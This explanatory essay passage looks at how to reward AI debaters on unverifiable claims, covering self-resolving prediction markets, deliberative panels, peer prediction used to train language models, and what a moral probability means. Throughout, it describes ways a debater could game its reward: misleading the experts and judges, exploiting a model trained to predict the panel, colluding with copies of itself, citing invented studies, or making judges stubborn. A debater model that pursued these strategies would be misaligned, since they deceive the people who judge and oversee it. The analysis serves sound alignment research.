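Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, work out when scoring people against a later forecast gives them a reason to be honest. In their market, participants forecast in turn, seeing all earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last forecast then serves as the outcome, and the market pays each participant for how much they improved on the previous forecast, except for the last few, who receive a flat fee.

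Participants may lie to influence the person who sets the target. In one example, a participant's evidence points to 49%, and the next participant, whose forecast will be the target, has almost no evidence of their own. If the first participant reports 49%, their score is about −0.69. If they falsely report 99%, the next participant trusts them and reports about 99% too, which raises the first participant's score to −0.06.

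The remedy is to have enough people with independent evidence between a participant and the final forecast that a single lie has little effect on the forecast. In debate training, the experts should likewise have their own evidence and should not have read the debate. Otherwise, a debater could earn its reward by misleading them along with the judge.

The proof assumes that people with the same evidence would all agree. That is a reasonable approximation for the mask claim, but people who disagree about the minimum wage may interpret the same study differently. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their market with real participants.

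In a related experiment that Lehmann reviews, Karger and colleagues did use real forecasters. They told some of their 1,284 participants that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of proven experts. These participants were more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy, and about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes. But they may have assumed the experts would be close to the truth. If debaters instead expect the experts to be wrong about something, the reward gives them a reason to teach judges the experts' mistake.

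### A panel with time to deliberate

Nobody is an expert on the promise claim in the way an epidemiologist is an expert on masks. A developer could instead recruit 50 ordinary people, give them a weekend to read, question specialists and argue with one another, and then ask for their conclusions. The debater would earn a reward if a short debate moved the judge closer to the panel's conclusions. Those conclusions are a much better standard than a judge's first reaction because the panel has time to notice weak arguments.

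The panel's answer depends on who is on it. Fifty café owners and fifty café workers could study the same evidence and still disagree about the minimum wage. Random selection makes the panel representative of some population, but the developer has to choose which one.

The panel may also remain divided. Suppose 25 members end at 90 out of 100 on the minimum-wage claim and 25 end at 10. The average is 50, a rating no member gave. Rewarding a debater for moving judges toward that average would train it to make every judge undecided, which brings back hedging. A proper scoring rule doesn't help because the target itself is the midpoint. The developer could leave divided questions out of training, but that would exclude the most contested ones.

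Careful readers can also reward qualities that don't indicate accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.07 between people's ratings of forecasters' explanations and the accuracy of the forecasts. Raters favored longer explanations and those based on facts, but length was slightly associated with worse forecasts, and reliance on facts made little difference. These raters did not deliberate for a weekend, but if a panel that does has similar preferences, a debater could use the same long, fact-filled speeches to influence both the panel and the judge.

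Panels are also too expensive to use for every debate, so the developer would probably train a model to predict their conclusions. Debaters could exploit that model like any other fixed judge.

### Scoring answers against other people's answers

Peer prediction rewards people for answers that help predict what others say. It is meant for situations where nobody can check the truth but several people have evidence about it. For example, if a restaurant is good, honest reviewers will tend to like it, so one reviewer's opinion helps predict what the others will think.

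Rewarding people only for agreeing doesn't work well. Lehmann describes a game in which players label a picture and earn points when their labels match. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx," because the other player probably won't know the species. The game therefore rewards players for withholding what only they know.

More sophisticated methods are designed to reward rare knowledge. In the psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. Someone with unusual evidence then has a reason to give the answer it supports, because others with the same evidence will make that answer more common than predicted.

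Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence for them is too weak to recommend using them yet. One problem is that reviewers can collude. If they all say "reject" every time, they agree and collect their rewards without reading anything. When Gao and colleagues had people play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly, the players soon settled on dishonest answers that paid better. Players who received a fixed payment were more honest. However, the game made cheating unusually easy, and honesty required no effort.

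Researchers have often told people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining how the payment method works. This makes people more honest, whether or not the claim is true. Telling human judges the same thing could help, but a debater in training learns from the rewards it receives, so the method would have to reward honesty the most.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train language models. Several models answer the same question. A much weaker model then estimates how likely one model's answer is, both with and without seeing another's. If seeing Alice's answer makes Bob's easier to predict, Alice's score rises by

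log Pr(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log Pr(Bob's answer)

The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict poorly informed ones, because someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It regained most of its accuracy, even though the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. This method worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

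That is impressive for a method that needs no answer key. But the questions, on 85 subjects including law and philosophy, had correct answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy. For a contested proposition, things other than the truth can make answers predictable. If Alice supports a higher minimum wage for reasons typical of her party, her answer helps predict what other members will say, whether or not they are right.

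The mathematical guarantee also assumes that everyone shares the same background beliefs. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied group can make up for limited differences in those beliefs. But debate training usually uses copies of a single model, so the group has little variety, and the copies could settle on the same dishonest strategy without communicating. The guarantee covers only a participant who lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an unsolved problem.

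Peer prediction gives judges a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't stop a debater from misleading them. If a debater cites an invented study, 20 judges who read the same debate could all honestly give the same wrong answer and predict one another's answers perfectly. To reduce this problem, the developer would have to compare judges who had learned about the question from different sources.

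### What 70% means for the promise claim

All these substitutes assume that it makes sense to assign the proposition a probability. Whether it does for the promise claim depends on what moral claims are. Realists think there is a fact about whether a person should keep the promise, whatever anyone believes. Anti-realists deny this, but they disagree among themselves about what people are doing when they make moral claims.

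| View of moral claims | What "70%" could mean | What a developer could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Realism: they describe facts independent of opinion | 70% confidence that the claim is a fact | Nothing directly |
| Expressivism: they express attitudes | Fairly strong or fairly settled support | The judge's attitude |
| Subjectivism: their truth depends on the speaker's values | A 70% chance that the claim follows from those values | The judge's opinion after more thought |
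| Constructivism: they are true if suitable people would agree to them | A 70% chance of such agreement | A panel's conclusion |
| Error theory: they try to describe moral facts, but there are none | A mistake, since the claim is false | Nothing |

For a realist, a scoring rule makes sense, but nobody can calculate the score. A panel's conclusion might be good evidence of the moral truth, but majorities have been badly wrong, including about slavery. Suppose a panel from a slave-owning society had given the claim that slavery is wrong a probability of 0.1. A debater who moved a judge from 0.1 to 0.6 would lose 0.25 points.

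If error theory is right, the best forecast is 0% for both the claim that a person should keep a promise and the claim that they should break it. A debater could then earn its reward by convincing judges that nothing is morally required, which few developers would want.

On the expressivist view, 70 out of 100 is not a forecast. One judge who chooses 70 might be certain that promises matter somewhat more than the law, while another might strongly suspect that promises matter much more but could easily change their mind. Both would get the same Brier score.

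A developer who doesn't want to take a side in this dispute could ask judges to predict something observable, such as whether they will still agree with the promise claim in a month. Their answers a month later give the scoring rule an outcome to use again, so the debater could be rewarded for helping judges predict their own considered opinions. But people who never change their minds can predict their opinions perfectly, so the debater could also earn that reward by making judges too stubborn to reconsider.
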